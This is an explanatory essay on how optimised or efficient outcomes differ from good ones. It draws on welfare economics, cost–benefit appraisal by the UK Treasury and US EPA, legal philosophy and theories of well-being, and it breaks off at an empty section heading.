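# Optimised Outcomes and Good Outcomes: How to Tell Whether Efficiency Serves Human Welfare

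## What optimal, efficient and good mean

Optimisation is the search for the option that scores best on a stated objective. People do it informally when they look for the shortest queue. Governments, firms and computer programs do it with explicit numbers, as when a hospital schedules its operating theatres or a finance ministry ranks road projects by benefit per pound. In this technical sense, "optimal" means only that an option ranks highest on an objective somebody chose, although in ordinary speech the word is praise. An optimal outcome may or may not be good for the people who live with it. Philosophers have worried about the difference between optimal and good outcomes since Aristotle.

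An optimisation problem consists of a set of options, constraints that rule some of them out (such as a budget, a law or the number of hours in a day), and an objective, which is the quantity somebody wants to make as large or as small as possible. In symbols, the optimised outcome is the x in the set X of permitted options that makes f(x) largest, where f gives each option its score.

Suppose a health authority has £400,000 a year for eye examinations and three ways to spend it, with these made-up results:

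| Option | People examined | Glaucoma cases found | Average journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central clinic | 9,000 | 180 | 50 minutes |
| Three branch clinics | 7,000 | 210 | 25 minutes |
| A travelling van | 4,000 | 160 | 5 minutes |

If the authority wants as many examinations as possible, the central clinic is optimal. If it wants to find as many cases as possible of glaucoma (a disease that destroys sight slowly, often without early symptoms), the branches are optimal, because they attract older people who would never travel into town. If it wants short journeys, the van is optimal. The best option changes with the goal, even though the clinics stay the same. An optimum is only the best of the options considered, and it also depends on the budget, because with £800,000 the authority could afford both the branches and the van.

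Any option, even a terrible one, is optimal under some objective, such as one that scores that option 1 and every other option 0. Calling an option "optimal" without stating the objective is therefore uninformative.

"Efficient" is more ambiguous, because people use it in two senses. Managers and engineers usually mean a ratio of output to input. On that measure, the central clinic costs about £44 per examination and the van £100. Economists more often mean the absence of waste, where nobody could get more of one thing they want without giving up some of another. Pareto efficiency is the version in which one person can gain only if someone else loses. A better ratio doesn't always mean less waste. The central clinic could cut its cost per examination by turning away patients in wheelchairs, who take longer, but that would eliminate no waste. The van costs more per examination but may waste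 nothing if its purpose is to reach remote villages. The ratio also depends on what counts as output. Per case of glaucoma found, the branches are cheapest, at about £1,900, compared with £2,200 for the central clinic and £2,500 for the van.

### What efficiency is good for

Waste is a loss to someone, though critics sometimes write about efficiency as if it were a vice. Kidney transplantation provides perhaps the clearest example of such a loss.

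Many patients with kidney failure have a relative or friend who is willing to give them a kidney but has an incompatible blood or tissue type. Kidney exchange lets two such pairs swap, so that each donor gives to the other's patient. In a hypothetical pool of four pairs, the only possible swaps are A with B, B with C, and C with D. If a coordinator notices the match between B and C first and books it, only two patients get transplants, because A and D have no one left to swap with. A coordinator who considers the whole pool before booking would match A with B and C with D, so all four patients would get transplants.

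This is easy to see with four pairs but impossible to see by eye with hundreds of pairs, three-way loops, and chains that start from a donor with no particular recipient in mind. Exchange programmes therefore use matching algorithms. The options are the possible combinations of swaps. The constraints are that each donor gives one kidney and that loops stay short, since surgeons prefer to operate on a whole loop at about the same time, before anyone can back out. The objective is the number of transplants, or a points total if the programme gives extra weight to some patients.

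The *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, the official American record, by Lentine, Smith and colleagues, lists 6,419 kidney transplants from living donors in 2024, of which 23.4%, or about 1,500, came through exchanges. The National Kidney Registry, an American exchange organisation that arranged its first transplant in 2008, has since announced its 10,000th by its own count. Some of these patients would eventually have received a kidney from a deceased donor instead. That kidney can now go to somebody else on the waiting list, where 3,743 adults died in 2024, so the gain passes to that person.

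The same record shows that American hospitals did not transplant 29.3% of the kidneys that surgeons recovered from deceased donors for transplant in 2024, up from 18.2% in 2013. That is roughly 9,000 kidneys, calculated from the year's donor and transplant counts. Not all of this is waste, because turning down a bad kidney can be the right decision. Among kidneys in the weakest band of the index that doctors use to predict how long a kidney will last, 69.5% went unused. But Lentine and colleagues report that 63.6% of the kidneys in that band that surgeons transplanted in 2017–2019 survived five years. Surgeons presumably picked the better ones, so the unused kidneys would probably have had a lower survival rate, but it is hard to believe that none of them would have kept somebody off dialysis.

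So here a more efficient system would also be a better one, in a straightforward sense. But maximising the number of transplants doesn't always determine who should receive one. Without pair D, the programme could match A with B or B with C. Either match gives two transplants and leaves one patient out, so the count gives no reason to prefer A's patient to C's. Someone has to choose between them using a further value, such as priority for the younger patient or for the one who has waited longest, and searching the pool can't supply that value.

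### What would make the outcome good

Part of the answer is welfare, or well-being, which means how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of:

- Hedonists hold that it is pleasure and the absence of suffering.
- Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants, usually with the proviso that one understands what one is asking for.
- Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.
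- Perfectionists hold that it is the development of distinctively human capacities.

All four camps can agree that a working kidney is good for the person who gets it, which is a large part of why the kidney case is easy. They would agree much less about a phone game that its players can't put down. A good outcome may also require more than welfare, if fairness or keeping a promise matters in its own right.

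Officials can rarely measure any of this directly, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the place of the aim that matters. The health authority counts examinations because it can't easily count the years of sight it saves. (Proxies have a habit of going wrong once people's jobs depend on them, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.)

### Means and ends, from Aristotle to Leo XIV

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle distinguished being good at reaching a target from having a good target. He defined cleverness as the ability to hit whatever target we set ourselves. It deserves praise if the target is noble, but is "mere smartness" if the target is bad. He argued that practical wisdom requires both cleverness and the right target, which comes from moral virtue, so nobody can be practically wise without being good.

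Aristotle also described a bad man who is clever. He calculates correctly and gets what he set out to get, but it is a great evil for him. His deliberation succeeds relative to a particular end, whereas Aristotle called deliberation good without qualification only when it succeeds relative to what is actually best. An optimised outcome differs from a good one in nearly the same way.

The account is weakest in explaining where the right goal comes from. Aristotle held that the best goal is evident only to a good person, because wickedness distorts everyone else's view of it. This is little help to a health authority whose members disagree about the van but all consider themselves decent.

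In *Sociological Categories of Economic Action*, the German sociologist Max Weber distinguished technical questions from economic ones. A technical question is about the most efficient means to an end that everyone concerned accepts without question. An engineer who has plenty of both iron and platinum and must choose one for a machine part asks only which makes the better part for the labour and other resources it takes. The question becomes economic once somebody asks what else the platinum could be used for. Weber saw that a technique can be flawless and still pointless. Someone could use all the most modern methods to manufacture atmospheric air, and nobody could fault the technical rationality of the process.

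From there Weber drew a distinction that sociologists still use. Formal rationality is the extent to which people can and do calculate their economic activity in numbers, which is greatest when they calculate in money. Substantive rationality is how adequately that activity provides a group of people with goods, judged by some set of ultimate values. A country could keep excellent accounts while its citizens went hungry. To call this a failure, a critic has to name the group and the values, and Weber thought the number of possible values was unlimited. His examples include social equality, the preservation of class distinctions and the pursuit of power by war, and he declined to choose among them.

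Max Horkheimer, a founder of the Frankfurt School of social theory, thought this refusal was part of the problem. In *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer (1947) contrasted "subjective" reason, which fits means to purposes that people more or less take for granted, with the older "objective" reason of Plato or Aristotle, which was supposed to judge the purposes as well. In the essay *End of Reason*, he described what was left of reason in modern life as "the optimum adaptation of means to ends". He worried that if reason can only select means, there is no reasoned objection to powerful economic groups abolishing majority rule when they find it useful, except that the plan might backfire. He blamed Weber for excluding our ultimate decisions from the scope of reason.

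Horkheimer described the loss better than he remedied it. The older view held that purposes exist in the structure of reality itself, which few people can now believe. But people argue about ends all the time without believing this, by asking what a goal is for, or whether they would still want it once they saw what they would have to give up for it. *A Critique of Instrumental Reason in Economics* gives a more modest version of Horkheimer's contrast, in which non-instrumental reason means reflecting on one's goals and trying to work out which preferences one ought to have. A health authority can do this as part of its ordinary work. Its members may still disagree, and Weber's point would then stand, but they would at least be addressing the right question, which is what goals to pursue.

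The most prominent recent version of the argument is in *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 encyclical (a formal teaching letter) on artificial intelligence. Leo grants that AI brings clear gains in efficiency and could improve some services. Following his predecessor Francis, he objects to the tendency to let efficiency, control and profit *alone* shape decisions, and most of the argument depends on the word "alone".

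Leo makes two complaints in the letter that are easy to confuse. In paragraph 104 he writes that every technical tool embodies priorities through what it measures, ignores and optimises. It is therefore not enough to ask whether people use a system for good purposes; somebody also has to examine its design and the picture of human beings built into it. This complaint is about what the objective contains, so a better objective would answer it. The second complaint, in paragraphs 112 and 113, goes further. Leo writes that when efficiency becomes the ultimate measure of value, people are tempted to see themselves as projects to optimise and lose sight of themselves as persons made for relationship. Making any single dimension of life absolute is "always a mistake", as when one species in an ecosystem expands at the expense of the others. Replacing efficiency with a worthier single dimension,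 such as intelligence, would therefore not satisfy him.

The ecosystem comparison doesn't justify "always", because an ecologist could write an objective that rewards balance among species and then maximise it. Would this answer Leo, or miss his point?

### Two diagnoses

A small case helps here. InfoVaticana's *Coherence and continuity in Magnifica humanitas* (2026) includes the story of a charity whose local branch manager set up a drive-through. People pulled up, collected their allotment without leaving the car, and were gone in seconds. A critic of the scheme found it efficient and utterly impersonal, and asked what was distinctively Christian, or even human, about it. (Some recipients may well have liked it. A person with a shift to get to, or one who is embarrassed to be there, might prefer not to chat.)

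If the critic is right that something went wrong, one explanation is that the manager had a misspecified objective, one that omits or misstates something its users care about. He maximised parcels per hour and left out company, which a lonely visitor may need more than tinned food. On this view, he should add company to the score and optimise again. The best plan might then be a drive-through on weekdays and a shared lunch on Saturdays.

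The other diagnosis is that maximising was the wrong response. A volunteer who talks to people because talk earns points is not really keeping them company, and offering more points won't change that. The visitor needs attention, and giving someone your attention is different from producing as much attention as possible. On this view, the remedy is to stop treating that part of the work as something to maximise.

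When an optimised outcome isn't good, the objective may have been badly written, or maximising may itself have been the mistake. A rough test is to imagine repairing the objective until nobody can name anything missing from it, and then to look at the option that scores best. If people no longer object, the objective was at fault. If they still object to that option, maximising may be the mistake.

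The test has a loophole. For any option, some objective ranks it first, so a determined optimiser can always meet the complaint by rewriting the objective, for example by awarding points for not treating charity as a matter of points. This is mathematically valid, but an objective written that way only records a judgement that somebody has already made by other means, and it does not help with the next decision. A repair should count in favour of the first diagnosis only if people could have written it down before they knew which option they wanted to rank first.

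## Checking whose gains and losses an efficiency claim counts

When an official calls a policy efficient, the first thing to find out is whose gains and losses were counted, and how much weight each received. Economists have two main criteria for efficiency, one named after Vilfredo Pareto and the other after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. Cost–benefit analysis is a practical method for applying the second criterion, with gains and losses measured in money. "Efficient" can refer to any of the three, although they support very different conclusions.

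### Pareto efficiency

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Booking two swaps instead of one in the four-pair kidney exchange is an example, as long as the patients who would have been in the single swap get kidneys as good as the ones they would have received. The case for such a change is very strong because nobody has to decide whether one person's gain outweighs another's loss.

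A state is Pareto efficient when no Pareto improvements remain. This is a much weaker reason to favour a state than being a Pareto improvement is to favour a change. Suppose two people divide £100 and each wants as much as possible. An even split is Pareto efficient, but so is giving one of them everything, since any change would take money from that person. A split of £45 each, with £10 lost, is inefficient, yet most people would choose it over giving one person everything.

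The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that an economy can be Pareto optimal even when some people live in luxury and others are close to starving, as long as nobody can help the starving without reducing the pleasures of the rich. He wrote that a society could be optimal in this sense and still be "perfectly disgusting".

People often associate markets with efficiency because of the first welfare theorem, which holds that a competitive market reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome under certain conditions. The proof starts from the fact that in a market equilibrium, each person has bought the best bundle of goods she can afford. If a different division of goods would make one person better off and nobody worse off, the person who gains must get a bundle that costs more than her income, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle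 must cost at least as much as their income, because otherwise they could have bought it and had money left over for something better. The new division therefore costs more than everyone's combined income. But at market prices, total income equals the value of everything the economy can supply, so the new division is impossible.

The proof requires a market for everything people care about, and buyers and sellers who are too small to influence prices and know what they are buying. It also requires that no one's consumption or production affect bystanders, as a factory's smoke does. Real markets break all of these conditions to some degree. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when information is imperfect or some markets are missing, market outcomes are generally not Pareto efficient. Even a perfect market starts from whatever people already own, so its outcome can be Pareto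 efficient while someone who has nothing that others want to buy goes hungry.

The second welfare theorem shows that, under further conditions, a market can reach any Pareto-efficient outcome, including a fairly equal one, if the government first redistributes wealth without changing anyone's behaviour. But no government knows how to do this on a large scale, because people respond to taxes on their earnings.

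### Sen's liberal paradox

Sen also found that respect for Pareto improvements can conflict with personal freedom. In his 1970 paper *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, he imagined two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

Prude would most like nobody to read the book. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he enjoys the thought of Prude's discomfort. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last choice is for nobody to read it.

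Under a modest principle of freedom, each man decides whether he himself reads a book. Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so by this principle nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so Prude reading it is better by Pareto's criterion. The three options therefore form a circle, in which each is worse than another by one of the two principles.

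One reply is that the men could agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd will not. Sen doubted that this solves the problem. Someone would have to check that Prude was really reading, which would itself intrude on his liberty. A man may also want his neighbour to read something but not think this gives him a reason to bargain over it.

The conflict arises because each man has preferences about the other's life, and the Pareto criterion gives these the same weight as preferences about his own. An analyst can avoid the conflict by excluding such meddlesome preferences, but that requires deciding which preferences count, a judgment the Pareto criterion was supposed to make unnecessary.

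### Winners who could pay the losers

Almost every policy makes somebody worse off, so a government that made only Pareto improvements would do very little. In 1939 Kaldor and Hicks proposed a more permissive criterion. A Kaldor–Hicks improvement is a change whose winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually compensate them. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the Corn Laws, the tariffs that kept grain expensive in nineteenth-century Britain. Repeal reduced landlords' income and made bread cheaper for everyone else. The government could have compensated the landlords out of the gains, but Kaldor thought that whether it should was a political question on which economists had no special authority.

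The change becomes a Pareto improvement only if the winners actually compensate the losers. Otherwise, the losers remain worse off, even though the winners could have compensated them.

Cost–benefit analysis puts this criterion into practice. Analysts estimate the most each winner would pay for the change, called their willingness to pay, and the least each loser would accept to put up with it, then subtract the losses from the gains. Many of these gains and losses have no market price, so analysts must infer one. In HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for judging spending proposals, the methods include comparing house prices near and far from green space, adding up what visitors spend to reach a free park, and surveying people. The Treasury trusts surveys less because the answers are often inconsistent.

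The Kaldor–Hicks criterion has a logical flaw as well as a moral one. Tibor Scitovsky, a Hungarian-born economist, showed in 1941 that a change can pass the test and that reversing the same change can pass it too. Suppose a village must choose between two farming plans, and only Ann and Ben live there:

| Plan | Total produced | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy | 10 cheeses, 5 loaves | 2 cheeses | 8 cheeses, 5 loaves |
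| Grain | 5 cheeses, 10 loaves | 5 cheeses, 8 loaves | 2 loaves |

Ann values one cheese as much as two loaves, and Ben values one loaf as much as two cheeses. Ann's share is worth 4 loaves to her under the dairy plan and 18 under the grain plan. Ben's share is worth 18 cheeses to him under the dairy plan and 4 under the grain plan.

If the village switches from dairy to grain, Ann gains and Ben loses. But Ann could give Ben her 8 loaves and keep 5 cheeses, worth 10 loaves to her. Ben would then have 10 loaves, worth 20 cheeses to him. Both would be better off than under the dairy plan, so the switch is a Kaldor–Hicks improvement.

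Suppose Ann didn't compensate Ben, and he asks the village to switch back. This time he could give Ann his 8 cheeses. She would have 10 cheeses, worth 20 loaves to her, and he would keep 5 loaves, worth 10 cheeses to him. Both would be better off than under the grain plan, so switching back is also a Kaldor–Hicks improvement.

Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. This prevents the contradiction, but it gives no answer in Ann and Ben's case. The problem is unlikely to affect a decision about a bypass, because a bypass barely changes who is rich or what the country produces. It is a greater concern for a trade agreement or a land reform, which can change both.

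### What a pound is worth to different people

Suppose a council is considering a road. It would save time for 1,000 households with incomes of £80,000, each of which would pay £300 for it. It would bring noise and fumes to 1,000 households with incomes of £20,000, each of which would need £250 to put up with them. The winners gain £300,000 and the losers lose £250,000, so the road has a net benefit of £50,000. It is a Kaldor–Hicks improvement because the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. If each winner paid a different loser £275, all 2,000 households would be £25 better off.

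Without those payments, the £50,000 is hard to interpret. How much a household will pay for something depends on how much it wants it and how much it would miss the money. A poor household may spend an extra pound on heating, while a rich one may put it towards a slightly better hotel. Each further pound adds less to a person's welfare than the one before, which economists call the diminishing marginal utility of income.

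Distributional weights try to correct for this. The Treasury's formula divides the median income of the country by the median income of the group in question, and raises the result to the power of 1.3. If the national median is £40,000, the road comes out like this:

| | Households on £80,000 | Households on £20,000 | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | +£300,000 | −£250,000 | +£50,000 |
| Weight | 0.5^1.3 = 0.406 | 2^1.3 = 2.462 | |
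| Weighted | +£121,838 | −£615,572 | −£493,734 |

The road now produces a loss of about £494,000. The formula follows from the assumption that the benefit of one more pound to someone with income y is proportional to 1/y^1.3. If so, a pound does about six times as much good for a household on £20,000 as for one on £80,000 (4^1.3 is roughly 6.06). Someone could accept this claim about how much good the money does without also holding the moral view that a benefit matters more when it goes to a person who is badly off.

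Nobody knows the true exponent. HM Treasury took 1.3 from a review of international evidence, and accepts in its *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* that the evidence is consistent with a range of values. The uncertainty hardly matters for this road, because any exponent above about 0.13 turns the gain into a loss, but it could decide the result in a closer case.

Income is also a rough guide to how much someone needs money. A retired couple may have a small pension and a large house with no mortgage, while a disabled person on a good salary may spend much of it on care. The Treasury tells analysts to adjust incomes for the size and make-up of the household, but this solves only part of the problem. Lionel Robbins raised a deeper objection in 1932, arguing that no observation can establish that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. But an analyst who rejects weights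 for this reason cannot treat the unweighted £50,000 as a gain in welfare either. That would assume a pound does everyone equal good, which is much harder to believe than the formula. The analyst can say only that the winners could afford to compensate the losers.

It can also be hard to tell who ends up with a benefit. If a new bus route makes a poor district more convenient, landlords may raise the rent until the tenants are no better off than before, in which case the weights would have favoured the wrong people. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026), a study by the consultancy Systra and the Institute for Transport Studies, deals with this problem of benefits passing from one market into another.

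Finally, weights can justify a great deal of waste. With the weights in the table, a scheme that took £100 from households on £80,000, delivered only £17 to households on £20,000 and lost the other £83 would pass, because the weighted loss is £40.60 and the weighted gain £41.90. The American economist Arnold Harberger made this objection in 1978. It suggests that there must be a cheaper way to get money to poorer people.

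### Leaving distribution to taxes

In *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, two economists at Harvard Law School, made the best-known case that laws should aim at efficiency and leave redistribution to taxes and benefits.

Suppose courts made rich drivers pay more than poor ones for the same accident. Anyone who earned more would face higher damages, so the rule would discourage earning, as an income tax does. Unlike the tax, it would also lead rich drivers to take more care than is worthwhile and poor drivers to take too little. A government could replace the rule with equal damages and a slightly higher income tax that redistributes the same amount. People's incentive to work would stay about the same, drivers would take the right amount of care, and the savings could be shared out. By the same argument,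 the council should build the road and use the tax system to help the households on £20,000.

Somebody has to change the taxes, but the council doesn't set income tax, and the people who do probably don't know about the road. Even if they acted, an income tax can't target the households beside the road. It would take money from richer people who never drive there and give some to poorer people who live miles away. Kaplow and Shavell's partial answer is that over many such decisions, gains and losses should roughly cancel out within each income group, leaving taxes to correct only the differences between groups.

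Zachary Liscow, a law professor at Yale, doubted this in *Is Efficiency Biased?* (2018). Richer people will pay more for almost everything, so rules that follow willingness to pay will tend to favour them repeatedly. Legislatures don't routinely adjust taxes to make up for it, so the errors add up instead of cancelling out.

Kaplow and Shavell are right that a good tax, where one is available, wastes less than a bad road decision. A council that relies on their argument should check that such a tax is available and be able to name the transfer it has in mind. If it can't, the road leaves the poorer households worse off while benefiting others.

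### Is wealth worth having for its own sake?

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, went further than Kaplow and Shavell by arguing, in essays from 1979 and 1980, that maximising wealth is a sound moral basis for law. He defined wealth as the total value of everything in society, measured by what people would pay for what they lack or accept for what they have.

Posner thought this improved on maximising happiness. Nobody can measure happiness very well, and a sadist's enjoyment would count towards it. To make money honestly, by contrast, people usually have to provide something others want, so a society that pursues wealth also rewards work and cooperation. He also argued from consent. Suppose a legal rule leaves some accident victims without compensation but is cheaper to run, so everyone pays less for insurance. People would have agreed to the rule in advance, so an unlucky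 victim has no more reason to complain than someone who bought a lottery ticket and lost.

This works best when people don't know in advance who will lose. The households beside the road do know, and there is no reason to think they would have agreed. Ronald Dworkin, a philosopher of law, also objected that people have not agreed to something just because they would have.

Posner was frank about the consequences of his definition of value. In his textbook *Economic Analysis of Law*, he described a scarce growth hormone that a poor family needs for a son who will otherwise be a dwarf. A rich family wants it to make a son of normal height a little taller. If the rich family will pay more, the hormone is more valuable to them in Posner's sense.

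Dworkin's essay *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980) contains the most famous counterexample. Derek owns a book that he would sell for $2, and Amartya would pay $3 for it. If a tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without payment, society is $1 wealthier. Dworkin argued that society is no better in any respect, even one that the injustice to Derek outweighs. In a second version, Derek is poor and ill, the book is one of his few comforts, and he would sell it for $2 only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and would pay $3 on the off chance that he reads it one day. The transfer still increases wealth, though it plainly reduces happiness.

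Weights easily solve the problem in the second version. Two dollars matter far more to Derek than three do to Amartya, so the weighted sum is negative, and the mistake was to use an objective that ignored this. Weights don't help with the first version if the two men are equally well off. The weighted sum then favours the transfer, as the unweighted one does, but many people would still object to the tyrant taking Derek's book. A defender of maximising can reply that people are miserable when tyrants can seize their belongings, and that a good objective would include this misery. But the objection doesn't seem to depend on anyone being miserable. People object because the book belongs to Derek, and on this view maximising was the wrong way to decide who should have it.

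Guido Calabresi, one of the founders of the economic study of law, replied to Dworkin the same year in an open letter, *About Law and Economics*. He conceded that an increase in wealth has no value apart from how it is distributed. But he thought that Dworkin had refuted a claim that few economists needed to make. Wealth and its distribution can both be ingredients of a just society, and someone can sensibly study one without believing that nothing else matters. Posner later retreated, and in *The Problems of Jurisprudence* (1990) he defended wealth maximisation mainly on practical grounds.

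Calabresi's position seems the most defensible of the three. It implies that an efficiency gain, such as the £50,000 the road adds, is a reason to go ahead only once somebody has said who gets the money and why that is acceptable.

### What governments count

British practice is close to this. HM Treasury allows analysts to apply weights but requires those who do to show the unweighted figures as well. The council would therefore present the road as both a gain of £50,000 and a loss of £493,734, and leave the decision to politicians. The Treasury also forbids analysts to reject a proposal merely because its ratio of benefits to costs falls below some threshold, since the ratio leaves out anything they couldn't price. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) found that decision-makers still placed too much emphasis on these ratios.

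Even so, the manual leaves some people out. The Treasury defines social value as value to residents of the United Kingdom, so by that definition noise that keeps people awake in Calais doesn't count. Benefits to people in the future count for less than benefits today. At the standard discount rate of 3.5% a year, a benefit of £1,000 in thirty years' time counts as about £356. Part of the reason is again diminishing marginal utility, because the Treasury expects future people to be richer. It uses a lower rate of 1.5% for health, on the grounds that an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable as incomes rise. At that rate the same £1,000 counts as about £640.

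The United States adopted distributional weights in 2023 and dropped them in 2025. Federal agencies follow Circular A-4, a guide to analysing regulations that the White House Office of Management and Budget first issued in 2003. *Issuance of Revised OMB Circular No. A-4* (Office of Management and Budget, 2023) replaced that version in November 2023, and Xie notes in *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* that the final text kept the draft's recommendations on distributional weighting. The Trump administration rescinded the revision in January 2025 and restored the 2003 version, in which the office asks agencies to describe distributional effects separately. In April 2025 the office's director, Vought, also revoked the 2023 edition of the companion guide for federal spending programmes and restored the 1992 edition (*Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, 2025).

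Whether a benefit gets a money value at all is a more basic question than how it is weighted. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finalised a rule on pollution from new gas turbines. Reilly (2026) reported in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* that the agency broke with precedent by putting no dollar value on the health gains from cutting ozone and fine particles small enough to get deep into the lungs. In its economic analysis of the rule, EPA (2026) calculated the turbine owners' costs, and described the pollutants' health effects in a separate chapter.

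The agency cited uncertainty, arguing that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision", according to Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. One of those estimates, Newsday reports, was that a rule on fine particles under President Biden would bring up to $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. A spokesperson told Axios, for *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), that not putting a money value on health is different from not valuing it. EPA has said that it will resume monetizing health benefits once its models are good enough.

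The spokesperson has a point in principle, since the British Treasury also accepts that some benefits have no sensible price and tells decision-makers to consider them anyway. But Resources for the Future, an environmental economics institute in Washington, points out that EPA had used peer-reviewed methods for decades to price these benefits. The normal response to an uncertain estimate is to publish a range. Without any figure, the money totals include what firms pay for cleaner air but not the health benefits to the people who breathe it, so anyone who looks only at the totals will treat those benefits as worth nothing.

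The omission matters more when the sums are larger. In September 2026 EPA repealed most of the limits it set in 2024 on greenhouse gases from power plants. An EPA fact sheet (2026) puts the savings at up to $310 billion. Closing fewer coal plants also means more soot and ozone, and Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the lost health benefits are worth more than double the savings EPA claims. It attributes 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050 to this repeal and the rollback of vehicle standards together. These figures come from the institute's own models and depend on assumptions about future electricity demand, among other things, so they could be well off.

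An agency that distrusts every such model can still calculate how large the health benefits would have to be to reverse the decision, and then say whether it believes they are smaller than that. The Treasury recommends this simpler calculation for benefits that are hard to price.

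## Checking which idea of welfare is being maximised

An analyst who has counted everyone affected and allowed for how much money they have still has to decide what counts as a gain to them. Suppose the manager of a care home has £50,000 to spend on making the residents' lives go as well as possible. She could ask them what they want and buy it, or buy whatever puts them in the best mood. She could pay for things she thinks make any life better, such as company and learning. Or she could buy a minibus and some ramps, so that residents can do more if they choose to. Each plan follows from a different idea of welfare and would change the home in a different way.

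### Satisfied preferences

Economists usually treat welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, partly because choices give some evidence of what people prefer. Willingness to pay measures preferences in money. Using this definition also respects the residents, who know more about their own lives than the manager does. An optimiser who followed it would supply whatever people choose for as long as they keep choosing it.

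But people choose things by mistake. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix his tonic with petrol that he believes is gin. Desire theorists usually rule out such cases by requiring that people understand what they are asking for. The optimiser must then work out what people would want if they knew more, which sales figures don't measure.

Information doesn't help when people have stopped wanting what they can't have. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If welfare is getting what one wants, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes. Elster objected that the fox dislikes them only because they are out of reach. He called such preferences adaptive and distinguished them from preferences formed by deliberate "character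 planning", as when a Stoic trains himself to want less.

Amartya Sen thought the problem was worst among the very poor, who often cope by keeping their hopes small. He cited a 1944 health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although Sen thought the widows were more deprived. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They showed no anger about it until a government programme taught them to expect better.

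An optimiser who relies on stated wants will neglect people who have given up. A care home resident who no longer asks to go out, for example, won't get an outing. Worse, anyone who controls what people can hope for can raise their satisfaction just by lowering their hopes.

Correcting adaptive preferences invites the charge of paternalism, because it means a manager telling a resident that her contentment isn't real. Uma Narayan, a philosopher at Vassar College, made a version of this objection in 2002, drawing on interviews with veiled women in a Sufi community in Delhi. The women complained that the veil was hot and restrictive, but they knew that it brought them respect and protected their daughters' marriage prospects. They were making a sensible trade-off among poor options, and an outsider who treated their choice as a symptom of adaptive preferences would miss this.

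The charge is much stronger against taking away an option than against adding one. Piping clean water to a woman's village requires no judgement about her mind, whereas banning the veil overrides her decision. Adding options still costs money that could have bought something people were already asking for. The fairest check is probably to widen the options, let people live with them for a while and then ask what they prefer. The manager should believe the resident if she tries a few outings and still likes her armchair best.

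### Pleasant experience

Hedonists would measure welfare by how people feel, not by whether they get what they want. An optimiser who followed this view would produce pleasant feelings by the cheapest means available. In the care home, this might be a mild drug that keeps everyone cheerful, if it costs less than visitors do for each hour of happiness.

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the best-known objection to equating welfare with pleasant experience. Nozick imagined neuropsychologists stimulating your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. Once inside, you would think it was real. He expected most people to refuse to plug in, and concluded that something matters to us besides how life feels from the inside.

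People may refuse simply because they prefer what they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. To test for this, Felipe De Brigard reversed the story in a 2010 study. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and to choose between staying in it and returning to reality. When they were told nothing about their real life, 46% chose to stay. When they were told that in reality they were in a maximum-security prison, 87% stayed. When they were told that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half stayed.

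If people cared only about pleasant experience, every student offered the Monaco life should have left the machine. Not all did, so the students were evidently strongly attached to the lives they knew. That attachment makes the other result awkward for hedonists, because 54% of those told nothing about what awaited them chose to leave, even though status quo bias would have pushed them to stay. Some were perhaps just curious. The prison case shows that reality doesn't outweigh everything else, but Nozick never claimed it did.

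In 2014, Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether. In his first test, 84% of participants rejected Nozick's original machine, but many gave reasons that the story was meant to exclude, such as the risk of a breakdown. He then described a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine half far more. When asked what would be best for the stranger, 55% chose the machine.

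So the usual intuition is weaker evidence against hedonism than philosophers long assumed. It is still evidence, because 45% favoured reality even when neither option was familiar and the alternative offered more pleasure. That is far too many for an optimiser to assume residents wouldn't mind being plugged in.

### Objective goods and capabilities

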